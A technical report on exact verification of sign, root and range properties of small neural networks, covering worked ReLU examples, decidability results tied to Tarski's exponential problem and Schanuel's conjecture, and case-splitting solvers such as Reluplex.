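# Exact verification of sign, root and range properties of small neural networks

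## What exact verification of a learned component means

Exact verification of a neural network means proving or refuting a precisely stated property for every input in a given region, not just the inputs somebody tested. It works best on a learned component, a small trained function that does one job inside a larger system and usually has few inputs and one output. Such a function might score a manoeuvre for an aircraft or measure how close a robot is to a dangerous state. A sign property is the claim that the function keeps one sign on a region, a root property that it has a stated number of zeros there, and a range property that its outputs stay within stated limits.

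These claims fall far short of full correctness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can define mathematically what recognising a cat means, so proving an image classifier correct is unrealistic. Engineers can still specify partial requirements, such as that a factory robot never exceeds a speed limit.

### The network model and two small examples

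A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to every entry of the result, though the output layer often omits this last step. Common activation functions are ReLU(x) = max(0, x), the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with values between 0 and 1, and tanh, with values between −1 and 1. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, which means that its inputs fall into finitely many linear regions and the network equals one linear formula on each. Networks built from sigmoid or tanh are smooth and have no such regions.

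*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) assumes that all weights and biases are rational numbers. This is not a restriction in practice, because every finite floating-point number in a trained network is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, and a solver that computes with fractions can use it without rounding. Finally, verification needs an input region, usually a box that gives each input a lower and an upper limit.

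Two functions on the region [0, 2] will serve as running examples:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 0.25

g(x) = f(x) − 0.25

As a network, f has one input, one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons and one output. Both hidden neurons have weight 1 on x, and their biases are 0 and −1. The output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0.25. The network for g differs only in its output bias, which is 0. Between 0 and 1 the neuron with bias −1 outputs zero, so f(x) = x + 0.25. Between 1 and 2 both neurons are active and f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) + 0.25 = 2.25 − x. The graph rises from 0.25 at x = 0 to a peak of 1.25 at x = 1, then falls back to 0.25 at x = 2. So the true range of f is [0.25, 1.25], and f is positive with a margin of 0.25. The range of g is [0, 1]. It is never negative, but it has no margin because it equals zero at both ends of the region.

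### Testing at points and proving for all inputs

Bollig gives a pair of networks that show why a few samples can be misleading. Both have two inputs and three hidden ReLU neurons. One computes the maximum of its inputs exactly. The other has less readable weights, and its outputs are close to the maximum at three sample points. It returns 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). Its output weights (0.24, 0.84 and 0.97) and output bias (0.07) are all positive, and a ReLU never returns a negative number, so the output is at least 0.07 for every pair of inputs. At (−10, −20), where the maximum is −10, the network returns about 10.06. This argument from the weights proves a range property for infinitely many inputs, and it also shows that the network is not a slightly noisy maximum.

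Taking more samples does not close the gap. Suppose a tester evaluates f at the 201 points 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 2, and finds it positive each time. Now add three neurons to f, in the combination

−1000·ReLU(x − 0.503) + 2000·ReLU(x − 0.505) − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.507).

This sum is zero outside the interval from 0.503 to 0.507 and drops to −2 in the middle of it. All 201 test results are unchanged, but the new function equals −1.245 at x = 0.505. A finer grid would detect this dip but miss a narrower one. Grids also quickly become impractical as the number of inputs grows. With five inputs, 201 points per axis requires about 330 billion evaluations.

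An inspector would notice weights of 1000, but training can hide a violation less obviously. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and right answers around them. They then searched for the wrong answers with a gradient-based attack, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and with a second suite of attacks. They kept only the 206 planted points that every attack missed. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from inputs with the correct answer, inside regions that extend 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction. The experiment shows that a strong search can miss an existing violation, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces such points, because these networks were deliberately trained to contain them.

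The same concern arose in aviation. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but they believed this could not rule out faulty behaviour somewhere in a network's continuous input space.

### Queries, and the words sound, complete and exact

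A property holds for every input in a region exactly when no input there violates it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how verifiers therefore negate the property and ask whether any input in the region satisfies the negation. The answer "yes" (SAT, for satisfiable) comes with a violating input, which anyone can check by evaluating the network on it. The answer "no" (UNSAT) means that the property holds throughout the region. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) stresses that "no" must mean that no counterexample can exist, not merely that none was found.

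The result of verification can depend on whether the property uses a strict inequality. For the property "f is positive on [0, 2]", the query is whether some x in the region has f(x) ≤ 0, and the answer is no. The same query for g has the answer yes, with x = 0 as a witness. If the property is weakened to "g is nonnegative", the query becomes whether some x in the region has g(x) < 0, and the answer is no.

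A verifier is *sound* if every yes or no it gives is correct. It is *complete* for a class of queries if it answers yes or no to every query in that class, rather than running forever or returning "unknown". These definitions follow *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023). Whether a verifier can be both sound and complete depends on the activation function.

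Other papers define "sound" and "complete" differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) applies both words only to the answer "true". A sound verifier returns "true" only for true properties, and a complete verifier returns it for all true properties. Szász and colleagues note that, under this definition, a program is complete if it searches for a counterexample and returns "true" whenever it finds none, although it has proved nothing. Bunel and colleagues call an algorithm unsound if it can only show that some false properties are false. Under the two-sided definition, such an algorithm is sound because it never errs, but it is incomplete.

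Completeness is of little use without soundness, and soundness is hard to test from outside the verifier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of SoundnessBench in which every query has a violating input, so a verifier that reports none probably has a bug. Many widely used methods are sound but incomplete. They compute an interval guaranteed to contain the network's outputs, and return "unknown" when that interval is too wide to decide whether the property holds.

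*Exact* means that the verifier answers the stated question with no tolerance added. *E-Globe* (2026) presents a method that is deliberately not exact in this sense. It bounds the minimum of a function from below and above, and can stop once the two bounds are within a chosen distance ε of each other. This is enough for f, whose minimum is 0.25, because any interval narrower than 0.25 that contains the minimum lies wholly above zero. The minimum of g is 0, so however small ε is, the method cannot confirm that g is nonnegative unless the lower bound happens to be exactly 0. Adding the tolerance to the query does not help, because the answer to "does some x have g(x) < ε?" is yes for every positive ε, while the answer to the original query is no. *E-Globe* reports deciding nearly all instances in practice, which is plausible where properties hold or fail by a clear margin.

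All of these definitions treat the network as a function on the real numbers. Szász and colleagues distinguish this theoretical model from the deployed network, which is a program that rounds after each operation, and show that a proof about the model may not hold for the deployed network.

### Reducing range and root claims to questions about sign

Showing that f stays below a limit c means showing that c − f is positive. Showing that f stays between a and b means showing that the smaller of f − a and b − f is nonnegative. Bunel and colleagues generalize this. For a linear inequality on the outputs, they append a layer that computes the difference between the two sides. They take a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or", and ReLUs can express both, since max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v). Verifying any Boolean combination of linear inequalities then means checking whether the output of the enlarged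 network is positive on the whole region.

The sign of the minimum settles that question, and its size is the margin. In their toy example, the network computes −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −2 and 2, and the claim is that the output exceeds −5. The network equals −|x₁ + x₂|, so its minimum is −4. Adding 5 raises the minimum to 1, so the claim holds with margin 1.

Proving the exact range of a function takes more than proving limits that contain it. To prove that the range of f is exactly [0.25, 1.25], one shows that f − 0.25 and 1.25 − f are nonnegative and then names inputs that attain both limits, here x = 0 and x = 1. Because f is continuous, it also takes every value in between. Proving a range claim with the tightest possible limits always involves showing that a function that touches zero is nonnegative. Here, one such function is f − 0.25, which is g.

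Verifying roots takes two more facts from calculus. If a continuous function has opposite signs at two points, it has a root between them, and the interval between them is called a bracket. If its derivative is also always positive or always negative on that interval, the function is strictly increasing or decreasing there, so the root is the only one in the bracket. For example, f − 0.5 equals −0.25 and 0.75 at the ends of [0, 1] and has slope 1, so it has exactly one root in that interval, at x = 0.25.

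The converse of each fact is false. On [0, 2] the function f − 0.5 has the value −0.25 at both ends but has two roots, at 0.25 and 1.75, so excluding roots requires proving a constant sign on the whole region. On [0, 1.5] the slope changes from 1 to −1 at x = 1, but there is only one root. A proof can split this region into parts and establish sign claims on each: f − 0.5 is negative on [0, 0.2], has slope 1 on [0.2, 0.3] with opposite signs at the ends, and is positive on [0.3, 1.5]. The method of brackets fails for g, which has roots at 0 and 2 but never changes sign.

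ReLU networks have no derivative at their kinks. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for treating the derivative of ReLU as a step function, which they say lacks rigour for the property they verify. They check slopes separately on linear regions. For a network with one input, the corresponding argument is that a continuous function with a positive slope on each of finitely many linear pieces is increasing overall, even without a derivative at the kinks.

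### Where such properties matter

Control engineering is the richest source of sign properties. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system an energy-like number, which is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. Finding one proves that the system is stable. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trains ReLU networks to be Lyapunov functions, and notes that meeting the conditions at sampled states does not guarantee that they hold in between. A Lyapunov function has the same difficulty as g, because its minimum has to be exactly zero at one point.

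Several papers leave that point out of the check. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes checking positivity only outside a small ball around the resting state (the origin). *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that values near the origin are so small that numerical artefacts can produce a wrong sign, so that neighbourhood needs a separate analysis. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, also exclude a small neighbourhood when they verify the decrease condition. As they acknowledge, their result therefore does not establish that the system settles at the resting state itself. One of their designs makes a positivity check unnecessary. It has the form ReLU(h(x) − h(0)) + ε‖x‖₁, where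 h is an ordinary network, ε is a positive constant and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. This function is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, whatever the weights of h.

Ren and colleagues verify barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function that is nonnegative on all starting states and negative on all unsafe ones. The system must also be unable to leave the set where the function is nonnegative. The first two conditions are sign properties. The third combines the function's slopes with the direction in which the system moves.

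Acceptance thresholds give range properties. For example, Katz and colleagues checked whether the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed number when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In this system, the lowest score marks the best action. Each of the 45 networks had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Their solver proved the property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Bollig describes binary classifiers that compare a sigmoid output with a threshold γ. Because the sigmoid is increasing, its output exceeds γ exactly when its input z exceeds ln(γ/(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.5, the query is whether z is positive, which doesn't involve the exponential function.

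A lender may require a credit score to be monotone in income, meaning that the score never falls when the applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. A ReLU network meets this requirement on a box of inputs exactly when its slope with respect to income is nonnegative on every linear region that has positive volume inside the box. The function f would fail on [0, 2] because its slope is 1 up to x = 1 and −1 after it.

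## Which networks have a terminating decision procedure

A class of verification queries is decidable if some algorithm correctly answers yes or no to every query in the class in finite time, which means a verifier for that class can be both sound and complete. Even where no such algorithm exists, each query has an answer, and it may be possible to prove that answer for a particular query. Decidability does not guarantee that the algorithm is fast. The question of decidability arises because the inputs are real numbers. A program that reads 32-bit numbers accepts only finitely many inputs, so trying them all would in principle decide any query about it.

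The activation function matters most here, because weights and biases contribute only additions and multiplications by constants.

### Piecewise-linear networks

ReLU networks have a complete exact procedure. Bollig proves this by translating queries into linear real arithmetic, a logical language whose terms are sums of rational constants and rational multiples of variables. Its formulas compare such terms and combine the comparisons with "not", "or" and "there exists", from which "and" and "for all" follow. Two variables can never be multiplied together. A ReLU neuron with input z and output y becomes the formula

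(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z),

where z is a linear expression in the outputs of the previous layer. Joining one such formula per neuron with "and" describes the whole network. Root properties fit into the language too. A one-input network N has exactly one root in [0, 2] if there is an x in [0, 2] with N(x) = 0, and every x′ in [0, 2] with N(x′) = 0 equals x.

One way to decide such formulas is quantifier elimination, which replaces a formula containing "there exists" or "for all" with an equivalent one that contains neither. For example, "there is a z with x < z and z < y" is equivalent to x < y. In linear arithmetic, each inequality involving the variable to be eliminated gives a lower or an upper bound on it, and a suitable value exists exactly when every lower bound is compatible with every upper bound. "For all x" needs no separate method, because it means "there is no x for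 which the statement fails".

For the function f from the previous section, we can work out for which numbers c some x in [0, 2] satisfies f(x) ≤ c. Between 0 and 1, f(x) = x + 0.25, so x must satisfy x ≥ 0, x ≤ 1 and x ≤ c − 0.25. Such an x exists exactly when c ≥ 0.25. Between 1 and 2, f(x) = 2.25 − x, so x must satisfy x ≥ 1, x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 2.25 − c, which again gives c ≥ 0.25. This eliminates x and leaves the formula c ≥ 0.25. The formula is false for c = 0, which proves that f is positive on [0, 2]. For g the same steps give c ≥ 0, so g reaches zero but never goes below it. The calculation ends even though g touches zero exactly, because every number in it is a fraction and two fractions can always be compared in finitely many steps.

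Bollig's own proof uses automata instead. It represents real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and builds, for each formula, a finite automaton that accepts exactly the strings encoding the formula's solutions. Addition and comparison have simple automata, and standard constructions combine them to handle "or", "not" and "there exists". A search through a finite graph then determines whether the final automaton accepts any string.

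### Polynomial networks

A network that squares its neurons' inputs goes beyond linear arithmetic, because squares can express products: xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. Tarski proved that the theory of the real field, which includes both addition and multiplication, has quantifier elimination and is decidable, as Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) recount in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. For example, "some real x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to the quantifier-free condition b² − 4c ≥ 0. If a statement has no free variables, elimination reduces it to comparisons between rational numbers, which a program can evaluate.

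Tarski's theorem covers every activation function that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe, including squared ReLU and softsign. Softsign, y = x/(1 + |x|), qualifies because it can be rewritten as y(1 + |x|) = x. This report later discusses practical procedures for such formulas, including cylindrical algebraic decomposition.

For any nonlinear polynomial activation, exact verification is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, if the networks may also contain neurons that pass their input through unchanged. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) cites Wurm for this result.

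### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's exponential problem

Sigmoid and tanh contain the exponential function, which no finite set of polynomial conditions can describe. Tarski asked whether his theorem still holds when the language also includes e^x. This question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, has been open since the 1950s. Isac and colleagues proved that verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations, where NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + ReLU(x)), is decidable if and only if the theory of the reals with e^x is decidable.

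Their toy network illustrates the first direction. It has three inputs, two ReLU neurons and one sigmoid neuron, and computes

y = 4·σ(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃)).

The query is whether inputs between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 1 and 2. If the sigmoid neuron has input b and output s, the condition s = σ(b) is equivalent to (e^b + 1)·s = e^b, because σ(b) = e^b/(e^b + 1). The rest of the query is already linear arithmetic, so the result is a formula in addition, multiplication, order and e^x. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would decide it, and the same rewriting works for tanh and NLReLU. The answer to the query is yes, because if all three inputs are equal, both ReLUs return 0 and y = 4·σ(0) = 2. The formula that Isac and colleagues print for ReLU has no solution when the neuron's input is exactly 0, but Bollig's formula above does not have this error.

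The second direction assumes a complete verifier for these networks and uses it to decide statements about e^x, such as e^(a+b) = e^a·e^b. Each operation gets its own variable, which gives p = e^a, q = e^b, r = e^(a+b) and r = p·q. The verifier handles only linear conditions and activation functions, so exponentials and products have to be expressed in those terms, using logarithms. The condition p = e^a means a = ln p, and for positive numbers r = p·q means ln r = ln p + ln q. Products with negative factors or zero follow by cases.

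What remains is to build the logarithm from activation functions. For x ≥ 1, ln x = NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, Isac and colleagues use the identity

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

The inverse sigmoid σ⁻¹(x) equals ln x − ln(1 − x), and 2 tanh⁻¹(x) equals ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x). Subtracting the second from the first and adding ln(1 + x) leaves ln x. At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which sum to −0.6931, or ln 0.5. The query can express this without the inverse functions by requiring that numbers a and b exist with σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x.

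One gap remains because verification queries use only "there exists", while statements in Tarski's problem can combine it with "for all". Alex Wilkie proved that every formula with e^x has an equivalent that uses only "there exists", but Isac and colleagues know of no procedure for finding it. They work instead with the function e^(1/(1+x²)). Angus Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to find such equivalents for formulas with that function, and proved that deciding its theory would settle Tarski's problem.

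The second direction depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the theorem shows that a solution to Tarski's problem would be enough to give a decision procedure, but not that it is necessary. Isac and colleagues leave that case to future work. The equivalence applies to the class as a whole, and many of its members are easy to decide. In the toy network, for example, y falls to 1 only if the sigmoid's input falls to ln(1/3), about −1.0986. The smallest value that input can take is −1, so y always stays above 1.

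The first direction extends to other functions that can be written with exponentials and logarithms, such as softplus, Swish, the Gaussian e^(−x²) and softmax. GELU multiplies x by the normal cumulative distribution function, which has no elementary formula, so the rewriting does not apply to it directly.

### Why an exact zero is the hard case

To find the sign of a network's output at a single point, a program can compute an enclosure of the output and keep adding digits until the enclosure lies on one side of zero. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture* why this is not a decision procedure. The program stops with the right sign if the output is nonzero, but runs forever if the output is exactly zero, because every enclosure then contains zero.

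A network with two hidden tanh neurons shows how little the digits reveal:

d(x) = 2·tanh(x/2) − tanh(x).

Its value is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at x = 0.001, about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at x = 0.000001, and exactly 0 at x = 0. All three round to zero at nine decimal places. Computing more digits can show that the first two are not zero, but it can never prove that the third is.

Polynomial networks avoid this problem because the numbers that arise in them are algebraic, meaning that each is a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. An algebraic number of known form cannot be arbitrarily close to zero without being zero. For example, suppose a and b are integers, not both zero. Multiplying a + b√2 by a − b√2 gives a² − 2b², which is a nonzero integer because √2 is irrational, so its size is at least 1. Since a − b√2 has size at most |a| + 1.5|b|, a + b√2 has size at least 1/(|a| + 1.5|b|).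 For 1393 − 985√2, this lower limit is about 0.000348, and the true value is about −0.000359. Once a program has proved that a value's size is below such a limit, it can conclude that the value is zero and stop. For deep networks with exponentials, nobody knows how to compute such a limit in general.

### One hidden layer of tanh

Networks with one hidden layer avoid the difficulty because of a classical result about e. *An introduction to the strategy of transcendence proofs* (Waldschmidt, 2026) describes Charles Hermite's 1873 proof that e is transcendental (not algebraic) as the model for most later transcendence proofs.

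If the weights, biases and input are all rational, every hidden neuron applies tanh to a rational number. Since tanh(x) = (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1), each neuron's output is a quotient of polynomials in t = e^(1/n), where n is a common denominator of those rational numbers. Adding the neurons' weighted outputs gives a network output P(t)/Q(t), where P and Q have rational coefficients and Q(t) is not zero. The number t is transcendental, because if it were algebraic, tⁿ = e would be too. So P(t) is zero only if every coefficient of P is zero, which a program can check by expanding P. Otherwise the output is nonzero, and computing it to enough digits will determine its sign.

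For d at x = 1, t can be e itself, and the calculation gives

d(1) = (e − 1)³/((e + 1)(e² + 1)) ≈ 0.163.

The numerator is not the zero polynomial, so d(1) is not zero. By contrast, the network tanh(x) + tanh(x − 1) has the value (e − 1)/(e + 1) + (1 − e)/(1 + e) at x = 0.5. The numerators cancel, which proves that the value is exactly zero, as no decimal computation could.

The same substitution can settle a whole region. With u = e^x,

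d(x) = (u − 1)³/((u + 1)(u² + 1)).

The denominator is positive because u is positive. So d is negative for x < 0 and positive for x > 0, and its only root is x = 0.

In general, replacing each input with a suitable exponential turns a query about a one-hidden-layer tanh network on a box with rational limits into a polynomial query. The only other terms in it are powers of a fixed number t = e^(1/m), where m is a whole number. Tarski's elimination, with t treated as a free variable, leaves a finite list of polynomials in t to compare with zero. Because t is transcendental, computing it to enough digits settles each comparison. *Verisig* (2018), which presents a method for verifying systems with neural network controllers, proves that reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the parameters.

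This argument applies only to properties that concern the outputs alone. The claim N(x) > x contains both x and e^x, so the substitution no longer removes the exponential. The queries that Isac and colleagues build in their second direction have this mixed form, so they can be hard even with a single layer of activations.

### Why depth breaks the argument

A second hidden layer applies tanh to numbers such as tanh(1). The value tanh(tanh(1)) involves e^(2·tanh(1)), whose exponent is transcendental. The strongest classical tool here, the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, does not apply because it requires algebraic exponents. Kojelis and Lutz (2026) state the theorem in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*. If z₁, …, zₙ are algebraic numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals (no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero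 unless all the coefficients are zero), then e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ) are algebraically independent (they satisfy no nonzero polynomial equation with rational coefficients).

Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s, would fill the gap. The conjecture is that, for any complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ) are algebraically independent.

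The numbers z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2·tanh(1) are linearly independent over the rationals because tanh(1) is irrational. If the conjecture holds, two of the numbers 1, 2·tanh(1), e and e^(2·tanh(1)) are therefore algebraically independent. Neither of the two can be 1, and tanh(1) and e satisfy a polynomial equation, so e and e^(2·tanh(1)) must be algebraically independent. The test for one layer then works with polynomials in two variables. An expression built from these two numbers is zero only if all the terms in its numerator cancel.

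Without the conjecture, even simple cases remain unproved. Karimov and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that e and π are algebraically independent, although this would follow quickly from applying the conjecture to 1 and iπ.

### Macintyre and Wilkie's conditional answer

In 1996 Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the theory of the reals with e^x is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers. Under the same assumption, exact verification of sigmoid and tanh networks of any depth is decidable, by the first direction of the equivalence.

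Karimov and colleagues describe the procedure, which begins by rewriting a "there exists" statement as a single equation p(x₁, …, xₙ, e^(x₁), …, e^(xₙ)) = 0, where p is a polynomial with integer coefficients. An inequality F < 0 becomes F + e^t = 0 with a new variable t, since e^t takes every positive value. Adding the squares of several equations combines them into one.

If the equation has a solution, then at least one of its solutions is also a nonsingular solution of a system of n equations in n unknowns, so Newton's method can find it. The program lists candidate systems together with approximate solutions. For each candidate, a standard test can prove that a true solution γ of the system lies near the approximation. The program must then confirm that p is exactly zero at γ, which is the zero problem again. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, an exact zero always has an algebraic explanation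 that a search will eventually find. For statements that also contain "for all", the program lists logical consequences of a fixed set of axioms and of the "there exists" statements it has confirmed, until it reaches the statement or its negation.

The procedure never gives a wrong answer, so it is sound whether or not the conjecture is true. Its completeness is unproved, because it may run forever on some queries if the conjecture is false. The result is theoretical, since enumerating systems of equations is impractical for verifying a real network.

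Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that decidability is equivalent to a statement they called the weak Schanuel conjecture. Under this conjecture, a program can compute, from p and the system that defines γ, a whole number η such that p(γ) is either zero or larger than 1/η in absolute value. This is the counterpart of the limit for a + b√2. Such an η exists because the system has only finitely many nonsingular solutions, but it is not known whether a program can always compute it.

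Both problems remain open as of October 2026. In June, Berarducci and Gallinaro gave a new proof of the conditional result. They showed that, under the same conjecture, every true statement about the reals with e^x follows from axioms with a short description. The axioms describe an ordered field with a function that equals its own derivative and has the value 1 at 0. They also say that every nonempty set that is definable by a formula and bounded above has a least upper bound. A program could then decide any statement by searching through proofs from these axioms until it proved the statement or its negation. In October, Kojelis and Lutz still described Schanuel's conjecture as unsolved and the decidability of sigmoid verification as conditional on it.

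Bournez and colleagues call the hypotheses behind exact tanh verification contested. But Karimov and colleagues report that leading number theorists of the 1970s thought Schanuel's conjecture very likely true but extremely hard to prove, and that little has changed since. The conjecture implies that a complete procedure for tanh verification exists, so a proof of undecidability would refute it.

Wilkie's work implies, without assuming any conjecture, that any set of real numbers definable with e^x is a finite union of points and intervals. A tanh network with one input therefore has finitely many roots, unless it is zero everywhere.

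### Sine and unlimited iteration

The sine function can make verification undecidable because it has infinitely many roots. In a language with addition, multiplication and sine, a formula can define the integers: x is an integer exactly when sin(xw) = 0 for every w with sin(w) = 0. Every integer x meets this condition because the roots of sine are the integer multiples of π, and any other x fails it at w = π. Karimov and colleagues explain that the language can therefore express Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in integers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm solves this problem.

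This argument also applies to networks that combine squaring and sine and accept unbounded inputs. Such a network can have an input p between 3 and 4 and further inputs x₁, …, xₖ. Requiring sin(p) = 0 forces p = π, and requiring sin(p·xᵢ) = 0 then forces each xᵢ to be an integer. The squaring neurons can compute these products and any polynomial in x₁, …, xₖ. A complete verifier could therefore decide whether any such polynomial has an integer root, which no algorithm can do. Even for a single variable x, Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide whether any given expression built from x, rational numbers, π, ln 2, the exponential function and sine is nonnegative everywhere.

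The result changes on a bounded box, because every neuron's input then stays within a bounded interval and a formula needs sine only on that interval. Karimov and colleagues cite an unpublished result of Macintyre and Wilkie that the reals with e^x, and with sine and cosine restricted to bounded intervals, are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. Without multiplication, the theory of the reals with addition, order and sine is decidable under the same conjecture even on an unbounded domain. This theory covers networks whose only activations are sine and ReLU, because their weights are fixed rational numbers, so they never multiply two variables.

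Restricting inputs to integers also changes which questions are decidable. *Decidability bounds for Presburger arithmetic extended by sine* (2022) studies formulas with addition and sine over integer variables. According to Karimov and colleagues, the full theory is undecidable, but statements that use only "there exists", as verification queries do, are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. Their procedure depends on the conjecture for correctness as well as termination, so it could give wrong answers if the conjecture is false.

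Undecidability can also arise without any smooth function. Bournez and colleagues study a ReLU network that takes its own output as its next input, as in a recurrent network or a controller that acts repeatedly. They ask whether some starting point in one box ever reaches another box. With no limit on the number of steps, this is undecidable even when no layer has more than four neurons, because such a network can simulate any computer program. With a limit of T steps, the repeated network can be written out as ordinary feed-forward networks, and a decision procedure for linear real arithmetic can answer the question. A verifier can therefore check one step, then two, and so on, which will eventually find any violation that exists but will never end if there is none.

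| Class of network, with rational weights | Is there a complete exact procedure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and other piecewise-linear networks | Yes | Linear real arithmetic is decidable |
| Polynomial and piecewise-polynomial networks | Yes | Tarski's theorem on the real field |
| Tanh or sigmoid with one hidden layer, on a box with rational limits, for properties of the outputs only | Yes | A substitution leaves polynomials in a power of e, which is transcendental |
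| Deeper tanh or sigmoid networks | Unknown; yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds | Queries translate into the theory of the reals with e^x |
| ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and NLReLU together | Unknown; equivalent to Tarski's exponential problem | Queries and statements about e^x translate in both directions |
| Sine networks on a bounded box | Yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds | Sine is needed only on a bounded interval |
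| Sine and ReLU on an unbounded domain | Yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds | Fixed weights never multiply two variables |
| Sine and squaring on an unbounded domain | No | Queries can express Hilbert's tenth problem |
| ReLU network iterated at most T times | Yes | Copying the network gives ordinary ReLU networks |
| ReLU network iterated without a step limit | No | The iterated network can simulate any computer program |

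## Solving piecewise-linear networks by case analysis

Quantifier elimination and automata prove that every query about a ReLU network has a computable answer, but practical solvers rarely use either. Instead, they search through combinations of neuron phases. A ReLU neuron's phase is active when it passes its input through unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. Fixing the phase of every neuron turns the network into one linear formula. Solvers differ mainly in how they avoid examining most combinations.

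### From neurons to linear constraints

Each neuron with input z and output y is either inactive (z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or active (z ≥ 0 and y = z), as in Bollig's translation into linear arithmetic. Both cases are linear, and so is the rest of the query. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and each combination is a linear program, a system of linear inequalities with or without a linear function to minimise. The simplex method solves any linear program in finitely many steps, so trying every combination is a complete procedure. It is practical only for very small networks, because 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

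The function f needs far fewer cases than its two neurons suggest. On [0, 2] the input of the first neuron is x, which is never negative, so that neuron can be treated as active throughout. The second neuron has input z = x − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. Such a neuron is unstable, meaning that the known bounds on its input allow both phases. With y as its output, f(x) = x − 2y + 0.25, and the query "does some x in [0, 2] have f(x) ≤ 0?" splits into two cases:

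- If the second neuron is inactive, then x ≤ 1 and f(x) = x + 0.25. The query needs x ≤ −0.25, which contradicts x ≥ 0.
- If it is active, then x ≥ 1 and f(x) = 2.25 − x. The query needs x ≥ 2.25, which contradicts x ≤ 2.

Neither case has a solution, so f is positive on the whole region.

For g, the query is whether some x has g(x) < 0. The inactive case needs x < 0 and the active case needs x > 2. Both contradict the limits of the region, so no such x exists. The solver must distinguish < from ≤, because g(x) ≤ 0 holds at 0 and 2. Katz and colleagues point to extensions of the simplex method that handle strict inequalities. Optimisation software usually accepts only ≤ and ≥, so its users compute the minimum of g and compare it with zero.

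### Reluplex and Marabou

A general SMT solver can treat the two cases of each neuron as an ordinary "or", but it then tends to enumerate them. Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex, an extension of the simplex method, to postpone choosing between the cases for as long as possible.

Simplex keeps a table of equations that express some variables, the basic ones, in terms of the others. Each variable has a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. The values always satisfy the equations but may lie outside their bounds, and the method repairs them one at a time. It can change a non-basic variable directly and recompute the basic ones. To repair a basic variable, it first exchanges that variable with a non-basic one that can change in the needed direction without leaving its bounds, a step called a pivot. If there is no such variable, the constraints contradict each other and the answer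 is "no". The answer is "yes" once every value lies within its bounds.

Reluplex also lets a neuron's y differ temporarily from max(0, z). Once all values lie within their bounds, it picks a neuron where the two still differ and changes y or z so that y = max(0, z). The change may push other variables out of bounds, and simplex steps then bring them back. Reluplex splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a neuron only after correcting that neuron several times (five in the experiments).

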